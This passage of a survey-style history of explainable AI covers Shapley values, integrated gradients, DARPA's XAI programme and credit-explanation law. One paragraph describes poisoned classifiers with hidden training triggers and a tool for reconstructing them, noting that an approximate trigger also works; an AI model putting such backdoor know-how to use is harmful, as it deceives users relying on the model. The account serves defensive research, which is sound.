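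They also tested whether people divide credit the way Shapley values do. In one story, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and the group earned $5 because only the best result counted. Shapley values give the men $3, $2 and nothing. The answers from 52 crowd workers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, an earlier method for neural networks. This suggests that people find the Shapley division fair when they already know how the winnings depend on the players. Users of an opaque model don't know the equivalent rule, so the experiment could not show whether SHAP values would help them understand the model.

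### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, also began with properties that a good method should have, because they did not trust experiments to show which methods were good. One common test is to alter the pixels that a method ranks highest and see how far the network's score falls. But the score may fall only because the network has never seen an image with such gaps. They could not think of a test that would distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model.

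One property they required is sensitivity. If a case differs from the baseline in only one input and the output also differs, that input must get a nonzero number. Plain gradients fail this test. Suppose a lender awards one point for each $1,000 of income up to $50,000 and nothing beyond that. For an applicant who earns $80,000, a small change in income doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is zero, even though income contributed 50 points.

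"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" also requires implementation invariance, meaning that two networks with the same output for every possible input must get the same attributions. DeepLIFT does not meet this requirement. The requirement makes sense for someone who wants to know how the outputs depend on the inputs. But if two networks compute the same outputs in different ways, a method that satisfies it cannot reveal which way either network uses.

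The method they proposed, integrated gradients, avoids the flat region by calculating gradients all the way from the baseline to the case in question:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

Here x is the input, x′ is the baseline and F is the network. As t goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + t(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. In practice, a program calculates the gradient at a series of points along this line and averages the results. It then multiplies each feature's average gradient by the difference between that feature's input and baseline values. For the applicant who earns $80,000 and a baseline of no income, the gradient is one point per $1,000 for the first five-eighths of the line and zero after that. The average is 0.625, and multiplying it by 80 gives the correct 50 points.

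For the toy score with a baseline of (0, 0), both inputs equal t along the path. The gradient for the job is 4 + 6t, which averages 7, and the gradient for the history is 2 + 6t, which averages 5. The two averages again add up to the rise of 12. This property, called completeness, holds for nearly any network because of the fundamental theorem of calculus. Developers can also use it to check the approximation. With 50 blends, a program gets 7.06 and 5.06, a total that is 1% too high. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 blends to come within 5%, and advised developers to add more if the total was wrong.

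Integrated gradients and Shapley values can assign credit differently. Suppose a score is the lower of two ratings, the baseline is (0, 0) and the applicant has ratings of 1 and 3. The first rating is the lower one all along the straight path from the baseline, so integrated gradients give it all the credit. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the ratings could be raised. Raising either one alone leaves the score at 0, so whichever is raised second gets the credit, and each rating receives ½ on average. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one answer to the other seemed "somewhat subjective", but argued that their method was the natural choice and that only the straight path always treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers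 later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves that other sets of properties do single out the method.

Integrated gradients were also useful for debugging. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a particular target, several atoms got identical attributions even though they were bonded to different neighbours. Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to the network's design, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. They also found that, in a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, the name "charles" had become a sign of a yes-or-no question.

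### Five sets of numbers for one applicant

Nothing about the applicant or the lender's formula changes between the rows of this table.

| Method | Compared with | Steady job | Long history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Tiny changes to this applicant | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| LIME, with weights that halve | All four cases, nearest ones first | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Shapley values or integrated gradients | No job, short history (0, 0) | 7 | 5 | 12 |
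| Shapley values or integrated gradients | No job, long history (0, 1) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| SHAP | The average applicant | 4.25 | 3.25 | 7.5 |

All of these numbers are correct, but they suit different questions. An applicant thinking of leaving a job needs the 10 from the gradient. A lender who wants to divide the applicant's whole lead over someone with neither a job nor a credit history needs the 7 and 5. With a baseline of (0, 1), credit history gets nothing because the comparison applicant also has a long history. That reasonably explains why this applicant did better than an unemployed one with the same record, but anyone who took it to mean that the lender ignores credit history would be badly misled.

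The user still has to choose a baseline, as with the refused applicant. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a black picture, because it contains no object and most networks give it a score near zero. But an input that equals its baseline always gets zero credit, so a black pixel gets none even if the network recognised a black cat by its fur. They also noted that an image of random noise would work as a baseline, though black may produce cleaner visualisations.

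None of the rows shows that 6 of the points depend on having both a job and a long history, because the list gives only one number per input. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not deal with interactions between inputs.

Other researchers looked for alternatives to lists of input scores. Concept-based methods measure how much a recognisable idea, such as stripes, affects a model's output. Training-example methods identify the training cases that most influenced a prediction. Counterfactual explanations attracted particular interest from lawyers.

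### The methods in use in 2025 and 2026

These methods are still the most widely used. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 24 had used feature attribution in a recent project, 10 had used concept-based methods and 3 had used methods based on training examples. Those 24 named 16 different attribution techniques. Researchers who develop new methods have partly turned to other approaches. Of the 617 conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed, 18% were mainly about attribution and 31% about concepts.

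The choice of method depends mostly on the kind of data. SHAP and LIME are common for tables and text. Of the 15 specialists interviewed in 2023 and 2024 for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, 8 used SHAP, 7 used LIME and 6 used gradient methods such as integrated gradients. Eleven said their methods were not sufficient for their goals. In finance, *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood of a 2024 survey of UK firms, reports that 81% of respondents using AI employed some explainability method. Shapley values and general rankings of feature importance were the most popular. Bank Underground's *Explainability in machine learning* (2026) still lists SHAP and LIME among the common methods.

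Grad-CAM and its relatives are the most common explanation methods for medical images. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, a 2026 review, they appear in 21 of 32 studies, compared with 4 for integrated gradients or plain saliency maps and 2 for SHAP. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* counts 76 uses of explanation methods, including 36 of Grad-CAM and 6 of SHAP. *Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (2026) reports that researchers have also adapted the Grad-CAM family to transformers, the type of network behind language models.

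These reviews count published studies, so they don't show how often doctors see heat maps in practice. Even in research, many medical models come with no explanation. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found an explanation method in only 40 of 213 studies, and *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* found one in 47 of 127.

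The older methods have probably survived partly because they are convenient. When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked people why they had chosen their method, 18 of the 34 said it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 said it was popular, and 10 mentioned rigorous research. Standard software also comes with default settings that users can accept without thinking. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared methods using the libraries' defaults, which were 5,000 variants for LIME and 50 steps from a baseline of zero for integrated gradients. In a table of loan applicants, a baseline of zero could mean comparing each applicant with a newborn who has no income, or with a typical applicant if the developer has rescaled the data so that zero is the average.

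## The DARPA explainable AI programme, 2015 to 2021

Machine-learning researchers developed most of the attribution methods of the 2010s, and tested them on models much more often than on people. DARPA, the US defence research agency, wanted explanations for people who use AI systems but did not build them. It began planning its explainable AI programme in 2015, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective by the programme's own managers and lead evaluator. The agency spent a year consulting researchers and called for proposals in August 2016. The research teams started work in May 2017 and finished in 2021.

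### What analysts and operators needed to know

DARPA had two kinds of military user in mind. In *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe an intelligence analyst whose software flags items in large collections of video and other data. Many of these are false alarms, and the patterns in the data change over time, so the analyst must decide which items to pursue and which to report as evidence. The other user is an operator who directs autonomous vehicles and must decide after each mission which tasks to give them next.

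In August 2016 David Gunning, the programme's first manager, briefed potential bidders with slides titled *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*. He listed six questions users would have: Why did the system do that? Why not something else? When does it succeed? When does it fail? When can I trust it? How do I correct an error?

MYCIN could answer the first question and, when it had ruled out an organism, the second. The questions about success, failure and trust are harder because they concern cases that haven't happened yet, and a trace or heat map for one decision answers them only indirectly. DARPA still included them, defining an explainable system as one that can give a user its rationale, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in the future. A list of SHAP values provides the rationale at most. DARPA was less ambitious about correcting errors, which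 Gunning's slides list as "extra credit".

### Three strategies and a notional graph

Gunning also showed the bidders a graph of machine-learning methods, with predictive accuracy on one axis and explainability on the other. Deep learning had the highest accuracy and the lowest explainability, and decision trees had the reverse. The programme assumed that developers usually had to trade off accuracy against explainability, and it aimed to find methods that improved this trade-off.

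The explainability axis was labelled "notional" because the graph illustrated an assumption rather than measurements. Gunning and colleagues maintain that the assumption fitted the research of the time. It fitted the pneumonia studies poorly, since learned rules had performed almost as well as the best neural network, and Rudin was soon arguing against the trade-off altogether.

DARPA proposed three strategies for improving on it:

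- **Deep explanation** changes a neural network or its training so that it learns features people can recognise, or generates an explanation along with its answer.
- **Interpretable models** learn a structure that people can follow, such as a list of rules or a set of causal relationships.
- **Model induction** experiments with a finished model as a black box and fits a surrogate to it. LIME was one of DARPA's examples.

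Deep explanation covered quite different methods. A team led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN matched individual neurons in a network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that its system could explain that an object was a bicycle because it had both. Another method was to train a second network to write explanations, much as other networks write captions for photographs. Gunning's progress report of November 2017, also titled *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, includes a sentence of this general kind, which identifies a downy woodpecker by its black and white colouring and the red spot on its crown.

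The second network could learn to write that good description of a downy woodpecker from descriptions of birds, even if the classifier had relied on the tree trunk. Gunning and Aha note that the second network need not identify the features that the classifier uses. Like REX in the 1990s, it could produce a sound argument for the right answer that had little to do with how the classifier had reached it.

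DARPA chose eleven teams to build explainable systems. Three worked on both data analysis and autonomous systems, three on autonomous systems only, and five on data analysis only.

| Lead organisation | Problem | Main approach |
|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | Both | Networks that produce explanations, adapted to what the user believes |
| Charles River Analytics | Both | Causal models inferred by experimenting on a trained system |
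| University of California, Los Angeles | Both | Graphs that break a scene or plan into parts, causes and goals |
| Oregon State University | Autonomy | Tools for people who test game-playing agents |
| Palo Alto Research Center | Autonomy | Shared terms for discussing a simulated drone's decisions |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Autonomy | Explainable reinforcement learning |
| SRI International | Data analysis | Answers about images, with the visual evidence |
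| Raytheon BBN | Data analysis | Neurons labelled with concepts, and similar past cases |
| University of Texas at Dallas | Data analysis | Probabilistic models with a logical structure |
| Texas A&M University | Data analysis | Simple models that imitate deep networks |
| Rutgers University | Data analysis | Training examples selected to teach the user |

Most of the autonomy teams used reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards. Each team had to include specialists in both machine learning and human-computer interaction. In 2016 DARPA expected to pay each team $800,000 to $2 million a year, so eleven teams would have cost roughly $9 million to $22 million a year.

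### Measuring the effect on users

A twelfth team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation and modelled the steps by which an explanation might help a user. In this account, the user receives an explanation, which they may or may not find satisfying, and it changes their mental model, meaning their idea of how the system works. A better mental model should then lead to better decisions and to trust that matches what the system can do.

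Each step can fail, so the programme measured them separately:

- Satisfaction is the user's rating of an explanation, for example for clarity and usefulness.
- Tests of the mental model check whether the user understands the system and can predict what it will do in a new situation.
- Task performance is how well the user does the job that the system is meant to support.
- Appropriate trust is the user's ability to tell when to rely on the system and when not to.

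Under this scheme, an explanation that only made people agree with the system more often could score well on satisfaction but fail the other tests.

The Naval Research Laboratory, the programme's independent evaluator, planned for four experimental conditions. Suppose analysts judge 100 video clips in each, with these invented results:

| Condition | What the analysts use | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
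| Control | The best ordinary system, which cannot explain itself | 70 |
| Without explanation | The explainable system with explanations turned off | 66 |
| Partial explanation | The explainable system with parts of each explanation removed | 71 |
| With explanation | The explainable system with full explanations | 75 |

Turning the explanations on adds 9 correct decisions. But 4 of those only make up for the explainable system being weaker than the ordinary one, so switching systems adds only 5. An experiment without the control condition would have overstated this benefit. The partial condition helps researchers find out which parts of an explanation are useful.

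In the first 18 months, the teams tested their systems on problems they chose themselves. For the remaining 30 months, DARPA planned to test the systems on common problems set by the evaluator.

### Oregon State's search for a better explanation

Dodge, Anderson and colleagues summarise the Oregon State team's experiments in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*. The team wanted users to be able to say when they would let an AI agent play a strategy game on their behalf.

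In the first experiment, 124 people without training in AI watched an agent control a tank and choose which of four areas to attack. One group saw no explanations, another saw saliency maps showing where the agent focused, a third saw bars showing the expected reward from each option, split by type, and a fourth saw both the maps and the bars. Participants predicted each of the agent's 14 choices before seeing it. At the end of the two-hour session, they wrote down how they thought the agent worked.

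Only the group given both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than the group given no explanation. The results for predicting the agent's decisions were less clear. Reward bars helped more than saliency maps, but every group predicted some decisions well and others badly, and the researchers found no sign that anyone improved with practice. Apparently, a person can learn to describe a system better without becoming much better at predicting it.

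Dodge and colleagues suspected the agent was part of the problem. It had learned which actions led to good results but had no model of how the game worked, so there might have been no coherent reasoning to understand. They built another agent, for a game based on StarCraft II, that predicts the results of possible moves and searches through them before choosing. Eleven students saw this tree of predictions, and eleven others saw a version with no look-ahead. The students with the full tree made 48 comments about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations, compared with 20 from the others. With so few students, the difference is only suggestive.

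The team also noticed that people had to invent their own method for studying the explanations, so it gave them one adapted from the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s to learn from exercises. Before a round of the game, the user writes down what should happen. Afterwards, the user records what happened, reads the explanation, says why the agent acted as it did and suggests changes.

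In a further experiment, experienced players with no background in AI looked for ten flaws in an agent's reasoning, all of which had arisen naturally in training. Everyone had the same explanations, but only some followed the review procedure. Those who did reported an average of 13.2 problems, and the others reported 6.3. Those who followed the procedure also found significantly more of the flaws, and a significantly higher share of their reports described real flaws, which suggests that the procedure did more than encourage people to report more problems.

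Both groups had explanations, so the experiment measured the value of the procedure, not of the explanations. Dodge and colleagues concluded that understanding an AI system is a form of learning, so designers should plan explanations as lessons.

### Charles River and the agent that had memorised its moves

The team led by the Massachusetts company Charles River Analytics began with Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) describe an agent that regularly finished most or all of the first level. It would approach an enemy and turn away at the last moment, as a skilled human player might.

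The team wanted counterfactual explanations of such moves, for example that the agent had turned west to avoid an enemy and would otherwise have gone straight on. To produce them, the researchers changed one thing in the game and recorded what the agent did. The results made no sense, and after a long search for faults in their explanation software, they began to suspect that the fault was in the agent.

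Druce and colleagues ran the game with fewer enemies or none, marked parts of the board as already visited, and moved the player to a new position. A competent player should have coped with all of these changes, but the agent's score collapsed each time. It had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met and had learned no general rule for avoiding enemies. The researchers compare the agent to an actor who leaves the room because the script says so and cannot say what would have happened in a different scene.

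An accurate explanation would have been that the agent had learned to make this move in this position. Trying to explain the agent was still useful, because it revealed a serious weakness that did not show in normal play. Other training methods reduced the weakness but did not remove it. In CoinRun, a game designed to vary between rounds, agents trained on 10,000 versions succeeded in about 80% of new ones with the original method and about 90% with a different one.

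Another problem with counterfactual explanations was that many different changes could have altered a decision. Druce and colleagues use an example from philosophy in which flowers die because nobody waters them. Either the gardener or the Queen of England could have saved them, but people blame only the gardener. A causal model can list all the changes that would have made a difference, but the team had no general method for choosing the one people would find relevant.

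Its last experiment used a small game based on StarCraft II, in which players could choose when to hand control to an AI helper. An earlier attempt had failed partly because nobody could explain such a complex helper to a beginner in an hour. The researchers now deliberately made the helper fail in about a third of the rounds, according to hidden rules. Under one rule, it stopped attacking when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

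After seeing explanations, players understood the helper better and scored higher. The researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations. Players became better at choosing when to use the helper, and some used their own units to draw enemies out of the bottom left so that the helper would keep working. DARPA wanted this kind of appropriate reliance. However, the researchers had planted simple faults that their software could describe. They also guided each player through the explanations and had them read some aloud, which is more help than most analysts would get at work.

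Even so, some players rejected correct explanations because no human would fail in that way. Others believed the helper was "scared of the big enemies". An accurate explanation of a machine's behaviour can seem implausible to people who expect the machine to think like them, and making the explanation more plausible could make it less accurate.

### Radiologists, drivers and poisoned classifiers

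Researchers across the programme ran studies with about 12,700 people. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through a study, and the other 10,800 took part on their own, for example on a crowd-work website. These people were spread across many separate experiments with different tasks and systems, so the results are weaker evidence than one trial of that size would provide.

Matt Turek, who took over from Gunning as manager in 2019, presented several of the results in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides from July 2021. In one project, the Rutgers team and GE Healthcare explained the results of a system that looks for pneumothorax, or air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, in medical images. Next to each new image, the system showed earlier images that it had classified as having or not having the condition. The Rutgers method, Bayesian teaching, treats the user as a learner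 and searches for the small set of examples most likely to lead that learner to the model's conclusion.

In a user study, radiologists were better at predicting the system's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition, which suggests that they had learned something about the system and were not just assuming it agreed with them. Turek gives no figures, and the result does not show that the examples improved the radiologists' diagnoses.

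Researchers at Berkeley built driving systems that take advice in words. A person can supply knowledge that was missing from the system's training, for instance by telling it to slow down near a school. Turek reports that advice made the driving systems safer and raised users' trust significantly more than explanations alone, again without giving the size of either effect. The gain in safety matters more, since being able to instruct a system may raise people's trust in it whether or not it follows the instructions well.

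The Carnegie Mellon team worked on poisoned classifiers, in which an attacker has planted a hidden trigger during training. Such a classifier might label ordinary images correctly but give the answer the attacker wants when an image contains a small coloured patch. The team built a tool that generates altered images to show what the trigger might look like, and the user then tests the likely candidates. In September 2020, a person with this tool did better than the automatic detectors of the time. The team also found that an approximate copy of the trigger worked, so someone other than the original attacker could exploit a poisoned model.

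### Guided Zoom and the claim about performance

Gunning and colleagues reported evidence that explainability can improve a model's performance, contrary to the trade-off the programme had assumed at the start. The clearest figures come from Guided Zoom, the Berkeley-led team's method for telling apart very similar things, such as species of bird. *Guided Zoom* (Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, 2018) starts from the observation that a network's first choice is often wrong even when the right answer is among its top few. On a set of dog photographs, the network's first choice was correct 86.9% of the time, but the right breed was among its top five for 98.9% of the photographs.

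Guided Zoom uses saliency maps to choose between the candidates:

1. The original network classifies the photograph and lists its top three or five candidates.
2. For each candidate, the method makes a saliency map and cuts out the patch of the photograph that most supports it.
3. A second network classifies the patch. It has learned from patches that supported correct answers in the training photographs.
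4. The method blacks out that patch, finds the next most important one and classifies it too, and then does so once more.
5. It combines the results for each candidate and picks the one with the highest total.

The total is 0.4 times the original network's probability plus 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 times the second network's probabilities for the three patches. Suppose the original network gives a bird a 50% chance of being a yellow-throated vireo and a 40% chance of being a yellow-breasted chat. The second network gives the vireo 30% on each of its three patches and the chat 70%, 60% and 50% on its three.

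vireo = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.38

chat = 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.54

Guided Zoom therefore changes the answer to the chat. With three candidates, it improved accuracy on all three of the test collections:

| Photographs | Original network | Guided Zoom |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% |

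With five candidates, the figure for birds rose to 85.4%. Bargal and colleagues also applied Guided Zoom to a stronger network, where it produced a smaller gain, raising the score for birds from 86.5% to 87.7%.

These results show that a technique developed for explanation can make a classifier more accurate. They are weaker evidence for the reason Gunning and colleagues gave, that training a system to produce explanations gives it extra guidance and so helps it learn better features, because Guided Zoom does not retrain the original network to produce explanations. It also adds a second network and up to 15 close-ups of each photograph, so a comparison with the original network alone cannot show how much of the gain came from checking the evidence. Higher accuracy also does not mean that people understand the new classifier better than the old one. Gunning and colleagues accepted that explanation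 may not always improve performance and that researchers had yet to work out when it does.

The Charles River experiment supports a different claim, that explanations can improve the joint performance of a person and a system. Druce and colleagues suggest that a simpler, less capable AI might make a better partner than a stronger one that people cannot predict. If so, maximising the model's accuracy alone, the measure shown in DARPA's graph, is the wrong goal for a system used by an analyst or an operator.

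### What the programme learned and what it dropped

Turek's summary of the user studies is more cautious than the programme's original aims. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations were more helpful when the system was wrong, and especially in unusual cases. These results would be important for appropriate reliance, but Turek doesn't give the size of the effects or identify the studies behind them.

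DARPA also wanted a computational model of explanation, a program that could predict how good and how effective an explanation would be. The psychology team was to deliver it after two years and then test its predictions against the other teams' results. The model would have let developers compare many designs without running an experiment on each. Gunning and colleagues admit that this was "a bridge too far". The team instead produced descriptions of how explanation works, which helped others design their experiments but could not replace the experiments.

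The programme also dropped the common test problems. In November 2017 the candidates included answering questions about images, recognising activities in video, driving in a simulator and playing StarCraft II. The managers soon decided that they would learn more by letting the teams explore a wide range of problems. The evaluators, led by Eric Vorm of the Naval Research Laboratory, instead developed a system for scoring the user studies on points such as the choice of task, participants and analysis.

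This probably led to better experiments, but it meant that nobody could directly compare the eleven approaches. Results about marines in StarCraft II and about chest images cannot show whether causal models explain better than teaching examples. The programme therefore never tested its three strategies against one another, although its plan had called for this. Turek presented the accuracy and explainability graph in July 2021 with new points for the programme's own techniques, but it was still labelled "notional".

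Gunning and colleagues concluded that explainable AI has no universal solution because different people need different explanations. They thought systems that automatically adapt explanations to each user were still far off. They also found that the most effective teams combined computer scientists with psychologists or specialists in human-computer interaction, and that researchers often needed encouragement to work outside their own field.

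### The programme's influence and DARPA's later work

The programme made the abbreviation XAI popular and brought the field much publicity. Gunning's progress report of November 2017 showed 14 press headlines from the previous eight months. The programme's managers describe it as a catalyst for research inside and outside the programme. That is plausible, but interest was already growing, and they offer no way to separate the programme's effect from the effect of deep learning's success.

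The programme seems to have had less influence on everyday tools. LIME and Grad-CAM, two of the most widely used methods in 2025 and 2026, appeared in 2016, before the teams had started work, and SHAP came from researchers outside the programme. The teams' code, papers and reports went into a public collection called XAITK. The programme's most distinctive contribution was probably its insistence on testing explanations with users, but many researchers did not adopt the practice, and user studies were still rare in the conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed.

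DARPA returned to the subject in June 2026 with AI Forge, a joint programme with the US National Science Foundation that also involves the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The programme follows a recommendation in the US AI Action Plan of 2025. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), its guide for university researchers, sets out challenges in interpretability, controlling AI systems and protecting them from attack. The agency now wants "operational interpretability", which should let users anticipate failures and be shown to work on realistic military tasks.

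The questions have changed along with the systems. In 2016 Gunning asked why a system had made a particular decision. In the 2026 guide, the questions are why an AI agent took a whole sequence of actions and how investigators can trace a failure to an event many steps earlier. The guide also calls for tests of cause and effect, because many current methods show only that a feature mattered, not which mechanism inside the model produced the decision. DARPA warns that automatically generated explanations can be "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead people to trust a system too much, and it wants such explanations checked continuously.

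AI Forge is too new to have produced answers to any of this. On 1 June, DARPA announced plans to launch a forum that summer to choose and fund university projects. An undated page on the forum's website, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results.

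## The legal right to an explanation, 1974 to 2026

DARPA's programme was meant for people who use AI systems. A loan applicant usually never sees the system that scores the application, and the lender has little commercial reason to explain it, so the applicant has to rely on the law. In the United States, that law is older than most of the research. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, in 1974, a year after the first journal article on MYCIN.

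### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2011), a set of amendments to the lending rules, explains that Section 701 of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to notify applicants when they take "adverse action" against them, such as refusing a loan. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires specific reasons. Under section 1002.9(b)(2), lenders cannot simply say that applicants fell short of internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

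The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, gives the details. A lender has 30 days to respond to a complete application. If it refuses, it must disclose the principal reasons, though the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender may not leave out a principal reason because it sounds odd. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the lender must say so, even if the applicant cannot see how the car's age relates to repaying a loan. If the lender automatically rejects anyone who has declared bankruptcy, it must give the bankruptcy as the reason. If a computer scores applications before a loan officer reviews them, the reasons must come from the stage at which the applicant failed.

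These rules demand a faithful explanation but not a plausible one, and they do not demand a justification.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a lender uses a credit score in refusing an application. The lender must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent enquiries about the applicant. The lender must still give reasons for the refusal under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the CFPB does not accept the list of factors behind the score as a substitute.

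### How a lender turns a score into reasons

Many lenders use scorecards, which award points for each fact about an applicant and add them up. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to find the main reasons for a low total. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among either applicants who only just passed or all applicants, and then give the factors with the largest shortfalls as the reasons.

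Suppose the pass mark is 58 and an applicant scores 35. All the numbers here are invented.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 33 |
| Length of credit history | 5 | 20 | 16 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 35 | 59 | 63 |

The applicant falls furthest short on credit history (15 points) when compared with people who just passed, but on income (13 points) when compared with all applicants. The result again depends on the choice of baseline, which the CFPB leaves to the lender, so a lender could lawfully put either factor first. The CFPB also accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results.

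Both methods assume that each factor has its own points. The 6-point bonus in the toy credit score already breaks this assumption, and no factor in a neural network has its own points.

In May 2022, the CFPB published a circular confirming that lenders who base credit decisions on complex algorithms still owe applicants specific reasons (CFPB, 2022). The law firm Cooley concluded in *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022) that merely using a model may break the law if it is so complex that the lender cannot say why it refused someone.

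The CFPB withdrew the circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), on 12 May 2025, when it withdrew 67 guidance documents at once, according to the consumer group NCLC. The law firm Krieg DeVault reports that the bureau believed it should withdraw even lawful guidance, and reissue it only where this would reduce compliance burdens.

The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so applicants have the same right to specific reasons as before. The CFPB had presented the circular as a reminder of existing duties, and the commentary still requires accurate reasons and makes no exception for complex models. Lenders no longer have an explicit warning, however, and may reasonably expect the bureau to pursue such cases less eagerly.

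### The dispute over European data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and applied since May 2018, covers far more than credit. Beaudouin and colleagues list it as one of three causes of the revival of explainability research in 2016. The other two are the needs of deep-learning researchers and those of companies building safety-critical systems.

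Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

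Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require organisations to give people subject to automated decisions, without being asked, "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences for them. Article 15 lets people request the same information. None of these articles mentions a right to an explanation. That comes from Recital 71, part of the introductory text, which lists "an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding in themselves.

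In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR contained no binding right to have a particular decision explained. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) restates the argument that the regulation's information duties mostly concern how a system works in general, not the reasons for one person's result. Even a binding right, it argues, would have applied only to fully automated decisions with serious effects. The paper also describes practical obstacles: complex models are hard to explain, the explanation might mean little to an ordinary person, and companies want to protect trade secrets and stop applicants from gaming the system.

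Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, that a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision is a right to explanation, even if the law doesn't call it that. They judged the information by what it enabled people to do, which at a minimum had to include exercising their other rights, such as the right to contest the decision.

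The disagreement was about whether "the logic involved" meant how the system works in general or how it reached its decision in the person's own case. A refused applicant who learns only that the lender considers jobs and credit histories cannot tell which of them to dispute. That favours Selbst and Powles's reading, but the legislators put the clearest wording in a recital, which is not legally binding.

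### Counterfactual explanations as a way round the dispute

Wachter and colleagues thought that people should get explanations whether or not the law required them, and proposed a kind that companies might be willing to give. In their example, a lender tells a refused applicant that it recorded an income of £30,000 and would have offered the loan at £45,000. The lender does not have to explain how its model works internally, and it reveals little of its formula. They wanted companies to give such explanations for favourable decisions too, and for decisions that were not fully automated.

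A counterfactual explanation can help the person affected understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and suggest what to change before applying again. An applicant who actually earns £50,000 would see from it that the lender had the wrong income figure.

A counterfactual explanation describes only how the model behaves. If a lender's model marked people down for their star sign, an accurate counterfactual would include the star sign, even though star signs have no bearing on whether anyone repays a loan.

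Finding a counterfactual is like training in reverse. A program keeps the model fixed and adjusts the input until the output changes. It solves

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the person's real data, x′ is the altered data, f is the model and y′ is the desired output. The first term penalises missing the desired output and the second penalises moving far from the real data. The program starts with a small λ, finds the best x′, raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′.

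The distance d determines what counts as a small change. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here k runs over the inputs, and MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how far people's values for input k typically lie from the median. If the MAD is £10,000 for income and four years for credit history, then earning £15,000 more is a distance of 1.5, and two more years of history is a distance of 0.5. Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce answers that change only a few inputs, which makes them easier to read.

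In the toy refusal, the applicant has a steady job and a short history, so a = 1, b = 0 and the score is 14. The target is 20. Because b is a yes-or-no answer, the program must try only 0 and 1. Otherwise it would choose b = 0.75, since 14 + 8 × 0.75 = 20. If each changed input counts as a distance of 1, the total to minimise is 36λ with no change and 4λ + 1 with a long history. When λ is greater than 1/32, the long history is the better answer, with a score of 22. The letter would read: "If you had had a long credit history, we would have approved your loan."

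An applicant with neither a job nor a long history needs a different letter. Changing only one of these leaves the score at 14 or 12, so the smallest change that works is to change both.

### Race, insulin and other awkward counterfactuals

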